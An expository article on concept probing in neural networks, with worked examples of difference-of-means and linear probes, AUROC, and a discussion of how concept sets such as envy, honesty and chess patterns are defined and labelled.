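# Higher-Order Human Concepts as the Reference Set for Probing Neural Networks

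## What a concept probe does

Concept probing is a method for examining the internal activity of a trained neural network. A researcher picks a concept, which is a property that people can name, such as envy in a story or circulatory disease in a patient's record, and gathers some inputs that have the property and some that lack it. The researcher then runs the inputs through the network, records the numbers it computes along the way, and looks for a simple formula, called a probe, that tells the two groups apart from those numbers alone. If the probe also works on new inputs, the network's internal activity carries information about the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to work on language in 2015. Researchers have since used it on image classifiers and on systems that learn by trial and error.

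### Activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. Each position in the new list is a neuron, and the number at that position for a given input is the neuron's activation. The whole list is the activation vector, which many papers call a representation or an embedding. Each input produces one vector at each layer, and we can treat that vector as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

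A language model computes a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, so a researcher who wants to label whole sentences has to reduce each sentence's vectors to one. The usual choices are the last token's vector, the average of all the vectors, or the largest value in each dimension across them. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance themes in text, tries all three and keeps whichever is most accurate on a validation set.

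The choice of layer also matters, because a concept that seems absent at one layer may be easy to find at another. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) notes that in image networks, colours and edges show up in early layers and more abstract properties nearer the output.

### Two tables and a small example

Every study of this kind starts from two tables with the same rows, which *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) calls A and B. Each row is one input, or "sample". Table A has a column for each neuron and contains the neurons' activations. Table B has a column for each concept, with a 1 where the concept applies to the input and a 0 where it does not. The network produces A, while people produce B or choose the records or software that produce it. Researchers then look for links between a column of B and the columns of A.

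Here is an invented example with six short stories, a layer of two neurons, and one concept, envy. The next paragraphs derive the scores in the last two columns.

| Story | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Envy label | Difference-of-means score | Linear probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 1 | 24 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 1 | 34 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
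| F | 6 | 11 | 0 | 29 | 1 |

Suppose also that both activations increase with story length, the second twice as fast as the first, and that stories C and F are long. The two groups have the same average length, so length does not predict the label.

### Difference of means

The simplest way to link the concept to the activations is to subtract the average activation vector of the other stories, (3, 5), from that of the envy stories, (6, 6). The difference, (3, 1), is a concept vector, a direction in activation space that represents envy. A story's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the vector, so Story A scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14. A higher score means the story lies further along the direction. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) scores new inputs the same way.

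A well-known example is the refusal direction in chatbots. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on matched prompts it answers.

The result depends on what goes into the second group. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes two comparisons that are easy to confuse: a property with its opposite, such as positive with negative sentiment, and a property with its absence, such as positive sentiment with no sentiment. For envy, the first comparison might use stories about people who are glad of a friend's luck, and the second might use stories in which nobody compares themselves with anyone. The two comparisons can produce different vectors, so researchers have to state which one they computed.

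### Linear probe

A linear probe also ends in a direction, but training finds it. The usual form is logistic regression, which turns activations into a probability:

probability of envy = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w₁ × (neuron 1) + w₂ × (neuron 2) + b

Training starts with arbitrary weights w₁ and w₂ and an arbitrary offset b, then adjusts them step by step to reduce a penalty that is large whenever the formula gives the correct label a low probability. In the example, the straight line that leaves the widest gap between the groups has the weights (2, −1). With these weights, every envy story scores 6 and every other story scores 1, so a cut-off at 3.5 sorts them without error. The difference of means does worse because it gives F, a long story without envy, a higher score than A and B.

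The weight on neuron 2 is negative even though that neuron is on average more active for envy stories (6 against 5), because the probe uses it to subtract out length. The weights of a linear probe describe how to separate the groups, so a reader who takes them to describe how the network represents envy will get the sign of neuron 2 wrong.

Pahde and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by planting artificial concepts in images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They could then compare activations with and without the concept and compute its true direction. At every convolutional layer of VGG16, on all three of their datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, but the linear classifier separated the groups better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also describes how two groups can overlap considerably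 along the line between their averages while a linear classifier still separates them fairly well. The linear classifier is therefore better for finding out whether the activations contain information about a concept, but there is a stronger case for the difference of means when the aim is to find a direction to interpret or manipulate.

### Neuron-by-neuron scores

The third approach measures how closely each neuron's activation is related to each concept, instead of looking for directions. Knauer and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label.

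To do this by hand, call a neuron "on" when its activation exceeds 3.5. Before anyone looks at the neurons, the envy label is a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. Neuron 1 is off for D and E, which settles those two cases, and on for the other four stories, three of which are about envy. Averaged over the six stories, it removes 0.46 of the bit. Neuron 2 is on for B, C and F and removes only 0.08. (Dividing by the label's one bit, a common way to normalise, leaves both figures unchanged.)

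*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) explains Network Dissection, the best-known method of this type for images. The method compares the region of an image where a unit responds strongly with the region that annotators have outlined for a concept, by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover.

These scores require no second model and identify a specific place in the network, but they miss information that neurons carry jointly. Neuron 2 seems almost useless on its own, yet the linear probe cannot reach a perfect separation without it. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such cases. A network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so concepts often spread over several neurons, and one neuron often responds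 to several concepts. A separate measure, selectivity, describes how specific a neuron is to a single concept.

### AUROC and held-out data

A score counts as evidence only if we measure how well it sorts the inputs. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each of the three envy stories with each of the three other stories gives nine pairs. On the difference-of-means score, C scores above D, E and F, while A and B score above D and E but below F. The envy story therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.78. With the linear probe, the envy story scores higher in all nine.

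AUROC needs no cut-off, and a probe can't score well on it just because a concept is rare. If 2% of patients have a disease, a formula that always outputs "no" is right 98% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is easier to understand and works well enough when both groups are the same size.

Neither figure is very informative when measured on the inputs used to train the probe. A layer with thousands of neurons has so many directions that one will nearly always separate a hundred examples, whatever their labels. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic-regression probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "dog" and "building", on a late layer of the image network ResNet50, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each concept. All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly, but their average accuracy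 on 200 new images per concept was 81%.

The remedy is to set some labelled inputs aside before training and score the probe only on those. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, for example, trains on 1,000 sentences and tests on another 500. "Decodability" means how well a probe predicts labels on such held-out inputs. Sharkey and colleagues also ask for test inputs that differ from the training inputs in ways that matter for the task, since under a random split both sets share the quirks of the collection they came from.

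### The concept set comes first

All three approaches take table B as given, so the list of concepts is an input to the method, just as the network is. If the table has no column for jealousy, the researcher will learn nothing about jealousy, however prominent it may be in the network. And even if envy scores high, a similar concept that was left out might have scored higher.

This restriction matters because networks do not have to use human categories. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock face. The network used a Fourier transform, a way of rewriting numbers as waves, where a person might carry digits. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and a concept set made up of carries would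 have missed it.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder finds directions before anyone matches them to concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large stock of directions, using only a few for each input. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of too many directions, and it uses no concept labels. For each direction, a researcher then collects the inputs that use it most and asks a person or a language model what those inputs have in common. Early work found directions that people named "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

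Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that concepts are inputs to a probe and outputs of a sparse autoencoder. They use this distinction to explain sparse autoencoders' disappointing results on known concepts. On 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on a sparse autoencoder did no better than classifiers built directly on the language model's activations. One likely reason is that the autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

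The names given to a sparse autoencoder's directions also need checking. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns were tied to random values. These scored almost as well as properly trained ones, 0.87 against 0.90, on a standard test of how well descriptions fit the directions. A direction with a plausible name may therefore reflect little of what the network has learned. A plain probe is the more direct tool when researchers can state their question beforehand.

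### Two standing difficulties

The first difficulty is that the labelled examples define the concept, as De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) point out in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*. A probe for "envy" learns whatever separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0. If another property correlates with the labels (a confound), the probe can use that instead.

Getting enough examples is the lesser problem. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that, across eight image networks, 250 examples were enough on average to reach 97.3% of the best accuracy they measured. Most of their concepts were visible attributes, such as a bird's yellow belly, so probes for concepts like honesty or envy may well need more examples.

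Label quality affects accuracy more, and the kind of error matters. Flipping 20% of the training labels at random reduced accuracy by 9.3% in relative terms. Using the original labels of a widely used bird dataset, of which 18.2% were wrong for the concepts probed, reduced it by 13.1%. Nearly all of those errors marked an attribute as present when it was absent. The drop was larger despite slightly fewer errors because random mistakes partly cancel out, while mistakes in one direction shift the concept the probe learns.

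The second difficulty remains even with perfect labels. A probe detects a correlation between activations and a concept, but the network's output may not depend on those activations. Lee and colleagues attribute this to researchers training the probe separately, after the network is finished. For example, a network that predicts hospital admissions might carry a patient's weight through several layers because weight was in the record, even if its predictions would be the same without it. A probe would still detect obesity. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probing only to suggest which parts of a network might matter for a concept, and that confirming the suggestion takes further work, such as changing the activations and observing the output.

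## Deciding what counts as a higher-order concept

A researcher has to decide which properties belong in the concept columns of table B before filling them in. Probing papers usually cover this choice in a sentence or two, and they differ on what makes a concept "higher-order". Some researchers in the wider literature doubt that a concept needs a human name.

### Definitions in use

Knauer and colleagues define concepts as "higher-order, human-understandable features", but this definition leaves open what the features must be higher than. For tabular data, one answer is the raw input features. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes a type of model whose designers treat a high-level concept as a nonlinear function of a group of correlated input features. An input feature is one entry in the raw input, such as a patient's heart rate, and "nonlinear" means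 that the effect of one entry can depend on others. For example, a blood pressure that is harmless in a resting athlete can be a sign of shock in someone whose heart is racing.

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from prototype theory, the psychological view that people sort things by how well they match a typical case. It defines a concept as an entity with a set of features that determine what belongs to it, and informally describes a high-level abstract concept as one that covers many entities. Its examples are ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

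A concept can be higher-order in the sense that it is far from the raw input, or in the sense that it covers many cases. "Contains the letter e" covers nearly every English text, but a single character is enough to show that it applies. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood, affects few patients, yet no single vital sign is enough to diagnose it. A workable definition needs both senses, so that a higher-order concept groups many different inputs under one idea and no single input feature reveals whether it applies.

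Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes what concepts do and leaves aside the old dispute about what they are. Concepts have an abstracting role, because they apply to some things and not to others. The Munich and London systems both fall under "metro", and anyone who has learned the concept can judge new cases fairly well. Concepts also have a functional role, because having one lets someone do things. A child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen but may still fail when one of the numbers is negative, so learning a concept comes in degrees. Binary labels record only the abstracting role, so a probe trained on them cannot show whether the network can do anything with the concept.

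Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This definition is broad, and the set of concepts that meet it changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had rich ideas about hunting that nobody now understands.

Barez and colleagues do not require their reusable units of information to be understandable to people. Their review uses "feature" to mean a geometric structure in the network's activations, such as a direction, while Knauer and colleagues use the word for properties of the input.

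Describing everything inside a network requires the wider definition. But a concept set can contain only human concepts in Freiesleben's sense, because its labels must come from people or from records and software that people have made.

### A checklist for the concept set

These definitions, together with the practical need to write a 0 or a 1 for every input, give five conditions for a concept that is going into the set:

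- It applies to inputs that differ from one another in other ways.
- No single input feature settles whether it applies.
- Competent people who label the same cases separately mostly agree.
- The researcher can state its opposite, and can say whether the negative examples show that opposite or merely lack the concept.
- A written rule covers borderline cases.

The condition about single features needs care with text, because one word can reveal the answer. Abdelwahab and colleagues discarded examples that contained words such as "envious" or "jealous" for this reason. But many weak cues can still add up. For ambition, a probe reached 87% accuracy on the average of the word vectors, before any layer of the language model had processed them. A concept can therefore meet this condition and still require very little computation from the network.

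Agreement is easy to measure. Four annotators in the same study judged whether envy was present in 500 short texts, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.75. This statistic corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If half the texts involve envy, two people who guess will agree half the time, so a kappa of 0.75 means that two annotators agree on 87.5% of texts. The team had revised its definitions two or three times by then. Members labelled examples using the draft definition and their own intuition, then looked for criteria they had been applying but had not written down. Low agreement at this stage often comes from a faulty definition, which a researcher can fix before training any probe.

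Researchers more easily skip the question of a concept's opposite, since "not envy" looks like a complete answer. Abdelwahab and colleagues asked for negative examples that were irrelevant to the concept and did not show its opposite. Their positive examples of ambition could not convey a lack of it, so a story about someone who has given up on a career belongs in neither group. The probe's score for such a story depends on how the probe extrapolates, which its test-set accuracy does not measure.

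The same team let annotators flag borderline texts as uncertain. They kept a text if all four annotators agreed and at most one had flagged it. They also kept it if three agreed against one, provided nobody had flagged it or only the dissenter had. This left 471 of the 500 envy texts and 360 of the 397 ambition texts, which the team used to check an automatic labeller. The rule is sensible, but it removes the hard texts, so the labeller's 93% accuracy on envy was measured on the clearer cases.

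*Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023) also requires that a concept not be confounded or depend on spurious correlations before it counts as "disentangled". Confounding is a fault to look for in the examples rather than in the concept itself. If every envious story in a collection happens to be long, envy is still a good concept, and the collection needs some short envious stories.

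### Five concepts against the checklist

All five concepts in the table apply to varied inputs, so the table covers only the other four conditions.

| Concept and input | Does one input feature settle it? | Do competent people agree? | Opposite or absence | A case that needs a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, in an image made of pixels | No, but a few neighbouring pixels do | Mostly | An even surface | The rim of a soft shadow |
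| Noun, in a sentence made of words | Often | Yes, with a manual | Any other part of speech | "Running" in "the running of the school" |
| Cardiogenic shock, in a record of vital signs and complaints | No | Doctors mostly do, given test results | Absence only | A patient whose shock has two causes |
| Envy, in a short story | No, if words like "jealous" are excluded | Yes, with a refined definition | Gladness at another's luck, or no comparison at all | Admiration with a trace of resentment |
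| Honesty, in a statement | No, and the text may not contain the answer | Only if they know what the speaker believes | Lying, or making no claim | A true statement meant to mislead |

An edge meets the condition to some degree, although most researchers would call it a low-level property. It is a contrast between pixels, so a single pixel cannot show it. It stays near the bottom of the scale because so little is needed beyond that one pixel. Engineers have written edge detectors by hand, and Freiesleben notes that the early layers of trained image networks closely resemble them. If a network received ready-made edge maps as input, an edge would be an input feature and would fail the condition outright.

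Part of speech is a borderline case, because the word alone sometimes determines it. "Furniture" is always a noun, but "run" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the rest of the sentence. A probe for nouns could get most cases right by memorising words, so ambiguous words are needed to test whether the network has used the context.

Whether a concept is higher-order depends on the network's inputs, and cardiogenic shock is the clearest example. A network given only vital signs and complaints has to combine several of them to identify it. If the record also listed the final diagnosis codes, the concept would no longer be higher-order, because the network could read it from one column. Knauer and colleagues' hospital data include a similar case. One of their concepts is a group of "other" disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance, and the network already receives an input feature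 for fluid and electrolyte disorders in general. The concept is narrower than that input, so the network only has to distinguish it from related disorders such as volume depletion. A concept set should therefore come with a description of the network's inputs, since the concept names alone don't show which ones are higher-order.

Envy counts as a higher-order concept, but only because it has a written definition. Abdelwahab and colleagues define it as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage, which the envious person lacks and either wants or thinks necessary to acquire. The part about wanting the advantage excludes simple indignation at someone's undeserved success.

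Honesty does not qualify as it stands, because it depends on what the speaker believes, and a sentence such as "The meeting is at three" does not contain that information. Unless the surrounding text supplies it, as when a narrator reveals that the character knows the meeting is at four, annotators have to guess. Many will mark false statements as dishonest and true ones as honest. The labels will then record truth instead of honesty, and a probe trained on them will classify sincere mistakes as lies. A researcher interested in honesty would do better to replace it with narrower concepts that annotators can label, such as "the statement is false" and "the character contradicts what we know they believe".

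### When a network represents a concept

A concept can pass the whole checklist and still play no part in a particular network. Freiesleben gives two conditions for saying that some part of a model represents a concept:

- Coactivation: the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes what the concept does in the model's predictions.

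On this account, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve ordinary sums. A probe provides evidence only about the first condition. Barez and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a feature, which must predict the concept and be causally relevant to it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a stricter three-part test, which they take from the philosopher Harding. The first two parts, information and use, correspond roughly to Freiesleben's two conditions. The third, misrepresentation, is based on the idea that a state can represent envy, for example, only if it can also misrepresent it. A researcher should be able to copy the relevant activity into the activations for an input that lacks the property and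 make the network more likely to treat that input as having it.

Freiesleben uses his conditions to argue that single neurons probably do not represent human concepts. In the original Network Dissection study, even the best image units overlapped with the annotators' outlines by only about 30%, and the researchers counted any overlap of at least 4% as a match. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane". Removing matched units usually did little damage. These are good reasons to doubt that any single neuron is "the airplane neuron", but a direction across many neurons might still meet both conditions.

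A network can also have a stand-in that fills a concept's role in certain contexts without capturing the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. Freiesleben reports a proposal by the philosopher Boge, who calls such stand-ins "functional concept proxies". Freiesleben also cites a loan model that could be made to approve an applicant who bought a bird. People with more pets may well repay more often, so counting pets could work as part of a proxy for creditworthiness on ordinary data. But the proxy fails when someone buys a pet, because the purchase doesn't improve their ability to repay. A probe for creditworthiness could score just as well on the proxy as on the actual concept, as long as the test applicants resembled the training applicants.

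In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) set out to test relations between concepts. They took their standard for what counts as a concept from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that concepts act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts and thoughts, are often learned, and are shared between people. They left out learning, since few doubt that networks learn, and turned the other conditions into four tests.

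Their images showed simple shapes in 18 made-up classes. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines, so that a "dax", for example, had ovals in a horizontal row with clean edges. Five image networks, three of them pretrained, went through the tests:

| Test | What a system must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change its label when the defining property changes and everything else stays fixed | About 98% correct |
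| Type | Let a probe trained on layout in some classes recognise layout in unfamiliar ones | About 75% after training in one setting, higher after training in many |
| Modularity | Keep shape and outline detectable after researchers delete layout | Largely passed |
| Causation | Stop telling apart classes that differ only in layout after researchers delete layout | All five failed |

The grounding result depended on the training data. When colour matched the class 99% of the time in training, the pretrained networks were right on only about 75% of test images without that link, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

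The failure on causation is the most important result for probing. A probe found layout in the activations, and the researchers removed what it had found, but the classifier could still distinguish layouts. One possible explanation is that the network represents "dax" separately from its component concepts and uses only that separate representation. Another is that the deletion was incomplete. The method removed only information that a linear formula can use, and the reported results come from a single round. Further rounds damaged all the concepts, including those the researchers wanted to keep. The result therefore shows that a probe can find a concept without finding what the network uses, but it does not establish that the networks lack causal concepts.

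The study also shows why agreement belongs on the checklist. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to sort new images. The majority answer matched the intended class only 63% of the time, mostly because people struggled to tell clean edges from fuzzy ones. The researchers reply that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk still has the concept of a cat. This is a fair reply for computer-generated shapes, because the rules used to draw them determine the correct label. Envy has no such rules, so the annotators' judgement is the only source of labels.

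### Concepts without human names

The most general objection to a concept set is that it may list the wrong things altogether. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. On this view, some concepts belong only to people or only to machines, and even the apparent matches probably differ when examined closely. One of their examples is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and whose general idea nobody has yet identified. Another is later work in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from a related program, AlphaZero, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

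Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also warn of confirmation bias. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model, now known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather give it a new name, such as "machine sentiment", as a reminder that it only overlaps with the human idea. More broadly, they propose inventing words for machine concepts and teaching them to people, and inventing words for human concepts and teaching them to machines.

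The gap may close as models grow and come to share more of our concepts, but the evidence on today's networks is mixed. Freiesleben points out that parts of a trained network often work well on new tasks, which would not happen if they had learned only quirks of their training data. But reusable concepts need not be human ones. He also cites work showing that image classifiers rely on fine textures that people do not use, even though these textures predict the right answer in ordinary photographs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim predict that systems which outperform people will probably widen the gap, since by definition we do not yet know how to do what they do. The chess concepts give this prediction some support.

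Another reply is that existing words are enough, because we can always combine them into a longer description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that this may be possible for any concept and object mainly that long descriptions are clumsy. But a probe needs consistent labels, and a paragraph of instructions can produce them as well as a single word can. Abdelwahab and colleagues already label by written definitions, including a 40-word definition of "investigation". The lack of a short name is therefore a minor problem for a concept set, but concepts that nobody has thought of are a serious one, because we have no description of them and no way to collect examples.

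Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar machine concepts, which the objection tends to treat as one. People can learn some of them with effort and a good explanation. Others, which they call alien concepts, would be impossible to translate into human terms. The chess concepts are learnable, and by Freiesleben's definition they became human as soon as one grandmaster could use and discuss them. No one knows whether networks contain important alien concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hopeful view as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. They offer no argument that either form is true, and say that interpretability research would be in serious trouble if the weak form were false.

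Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental evidence in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added an invented word to a small language model, Gemma, and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using answers that shared a property such as flattery or brevity. They then asked the model what the word meant and put its description into a prompt in place of the word. On average across seven properties, the invented words moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the training examples, and the descriptions moved them 83% of the way. Results varied by property. For answers that overuse the word "like", the invented word reproduced the whole effect, but the description reproduced only 32% of it.

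This result seems to offer only limited support for human vocabulary, because the researchers chose all seven properties, and all seven already had plain English descriptions. The experiment shows that a model can often put a human concept back into words, but not whether it could do the same for a concept of its own. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim came closer to testing that in their earlier paper, where they trained a word on answers that a Gemma model itself rated highly. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, the model rated its answers 3.8 on average, against 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. The word captured something of the model's preferences, but the difference is small.

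In the same experiments, when asked for synonyms of a word it had learned for one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". People don't associate this word with brevity, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4. An ordinary English word can evidently affect language models in a way that it doesn't affect people, so a model's own name for a concept needs testing before it goes into a concept set.

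Probing cannot show how common non-human concepts are, because it requires labelled examples of each concept it tests. Even if every concept in a set scores poorly, the network may still be relying on one that nobody has named.

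## Where concept sets come from

Most researchers reuse labels that someone made for another purpose, compute labels with rules, borrow a scale from psychology, or write a list of words and have a second model do the labelling. Others group the network's activations and then ask people what each group has in common. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, calls the first kind of concept predefined and the second kind mined, and adds that the choice of concepts depends on the task. For a pedestrian detector, body parts such as heads and legs are worth probing because the detector's output does not include them.

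| Route | Who chooses the concepts | Where the labels come from | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing annotated data | The makers of the original datasets | Human annotators, or software trained on their work | High, though others have paid most of it | Whatever the original projects had no use for |
| Rules | Experts in the field | A program | Writing the rules | Ideas that experts cannot put into code |
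| Psychological scales | Psychologists | The scale to which each questionnaire item belongs | Low | Traits outside the theory behind the scale |
| Open vocabularies | The researcher or a language model | A second model | Checking that model's work | Things the second model cannot recognise |
| Discovery in the network | The people who set up the search and name its results | The groups that the search finds | Naming and checking the groups | Patterns that nobody can name |

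### Existing annotated data

The best-known set of this kind is Broden, an image collection that *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced for matching single units to concepts. It combines five datasets in which people had labelled scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials or textures, mostly pixel by pixel. Software then gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. The resulting list has 1,197 concepts, each an English word with at least ten example images.

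To combine the datasets, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped words for position such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". A black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in one source received the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit that responded only to left legs would therefore match "leg" imperfectly, and researchers couldn't tell why from the concept set alone.

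Objects and scenes make up most of Broden's list, with 584 and 468 entries, against 47 textures and 32 materials. All the categories are visible properties, so the list excludes abstract ideas such as danger. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score poorly, and this happened in their own test with human raters, which used only units that people had managed to describe. In the first layer of an image network, the raters accepted only 37% of the labels from Broden, but 82% of the descriptions people had written. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% and 91%. Bau and colleagues attribute the large gap in the first layer to a shortage of suitable colour and texture words in Broden, even though it lists more than a thousand concepts.

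A long list also raises the opposite worry, that almost any unit will match something on it. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of those units, which preserved all the information in the layer, and comparing the mixtures with the same list. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did, so the list's length cannot explain all of the original matches.

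A match can still be ambiguous. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit that human raters called a window detector but whose match in Broden was the texture "chequered". Many windows are chequered, so both names fit many of the same images. To choose between them, a researcher would need images of windows without a grid and of grids that are not windows.

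Outlining objects by hand is slow, and later researchers looked for labels that took less work. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) needed only one label for each whole image. They used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. These classes are linked to WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by kind, so the researchers could add 473 broader categories, such as "motor vehicle", without looking at the images again.

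This is an easy way to get concepts that cover many different inputs, but a broader category does not always describe a neuron better. For one neuron, "recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck" applied to 0.3% of the images and gave an AUROC of 0.96. A description built from "public transport" and "motor vehicle", with cars excluded, applied to 1.6% of the images and gave an AUROC of 0.82. Bykov and colleagues found the same trade-off between breadth and AUROC in all four networks they examined. WordNet's categories are also kinds of thing, so this method can generalize from trucks to vehicles but cannot produce a concept like envy.

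For text, the equivalent of Broden is the linguistic tagset. Linguists have marked large collections of sentences with parts of speech, phrase boundaries and categories of meaning, and for years most probing of language models used these tags. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) needed such tags for unannotated news text, so they trained classifiers on the hand-tagged collections and used them to tag the news. This method can label any amount of text with little human effort, but the labels include the classifiers' mistakes. The classifiers were also based on BERT, the language model under study, so any confusion in BERT could have affected both the labels and the activations.

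### Rules that compute labels

In a board game, a program can compute concept labels from the position. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that learned chess only by playing against itself, so human games could not have taught it human concepts. The paper defines a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. One of the simplest returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others return a score, such as one for how freely the pieces can move.

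McGrath and colleagues took many of their chess concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine that rates a position by combining scores for material, king safety, threats and similar factors. They also wrote 116 functions for more specific patterns, such as forks, pins and pawn structures. Labelling then took little extra work. They ran the code on positions from 100,000 recorded games and had more than 50,000 training positions for every yes-or-no concept. No such program exists for envy, so people have to read the texts to label them.

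AlphaZero's activations contained much of this human knowledge. Once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, a linear probe explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall rating from about the tenth layer on. Early in training, the probe did very poorly.

However, McGrath and colleagues call the choice of Stockfish's rating arbitrary, since another engine, another version of Stockfish or a grandmaster would rate some positions differently. They also examined the positions where the probe's output differed most from Stockfish's rating. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's rating function can ignore a capture like this because another part of the engine searches further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network benefits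 more from accounting for the capture. These errors probably come from how Stockfish's programmers divided the work within the engine, not from a gap in what AlphaZero had learned.

Low scores can be just as hard to interpret. The probe for Stockfish's "threats" score did relatively badly, although probes for particular threats, such as checkmate or the loss of a queen, did well. AlphaZero may evaluate threats differently from Stockfish, or it may spread the information over more neurons than the probe could use. The "threats" score combines information about which threats exist with a judgement of how much each one matters. Researchers who probe for these separately have a better chance of finding out which one the network lacks.

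*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) takes its concepts from guides for human players of Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to build a chain between two opposite sides of the board. The simplest of the paper's nine patterns is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player fills the other, so the two pieces are effectively connected.

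The researchers could generate the boards, so they did not need to search recorded games for these patterns. For a positive example, they put the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added enemy pieces at random. For a negative example, they kept the same mix of pieces but moved the ones that formed the pattern to random cells. The two groups therefore differ only in how the pieces are arranged, so a probe can't succeed by counting them. A program can generate the 2,500 boards for each concept in moments.

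Moving the pieces still leaves some clues. Lovering and colleagues trained a second probe on boards whose cells they had scrambled in a fixed way, which preserves the information but destroys the patterns. The ordinary probe did little better than this control on two patterns that occur along the edge of the board. The researchers suggest that these patterns have so few possible positions that a probe can recognise them without using the structure of the game. The generated boards may also look unlike boards from real play.

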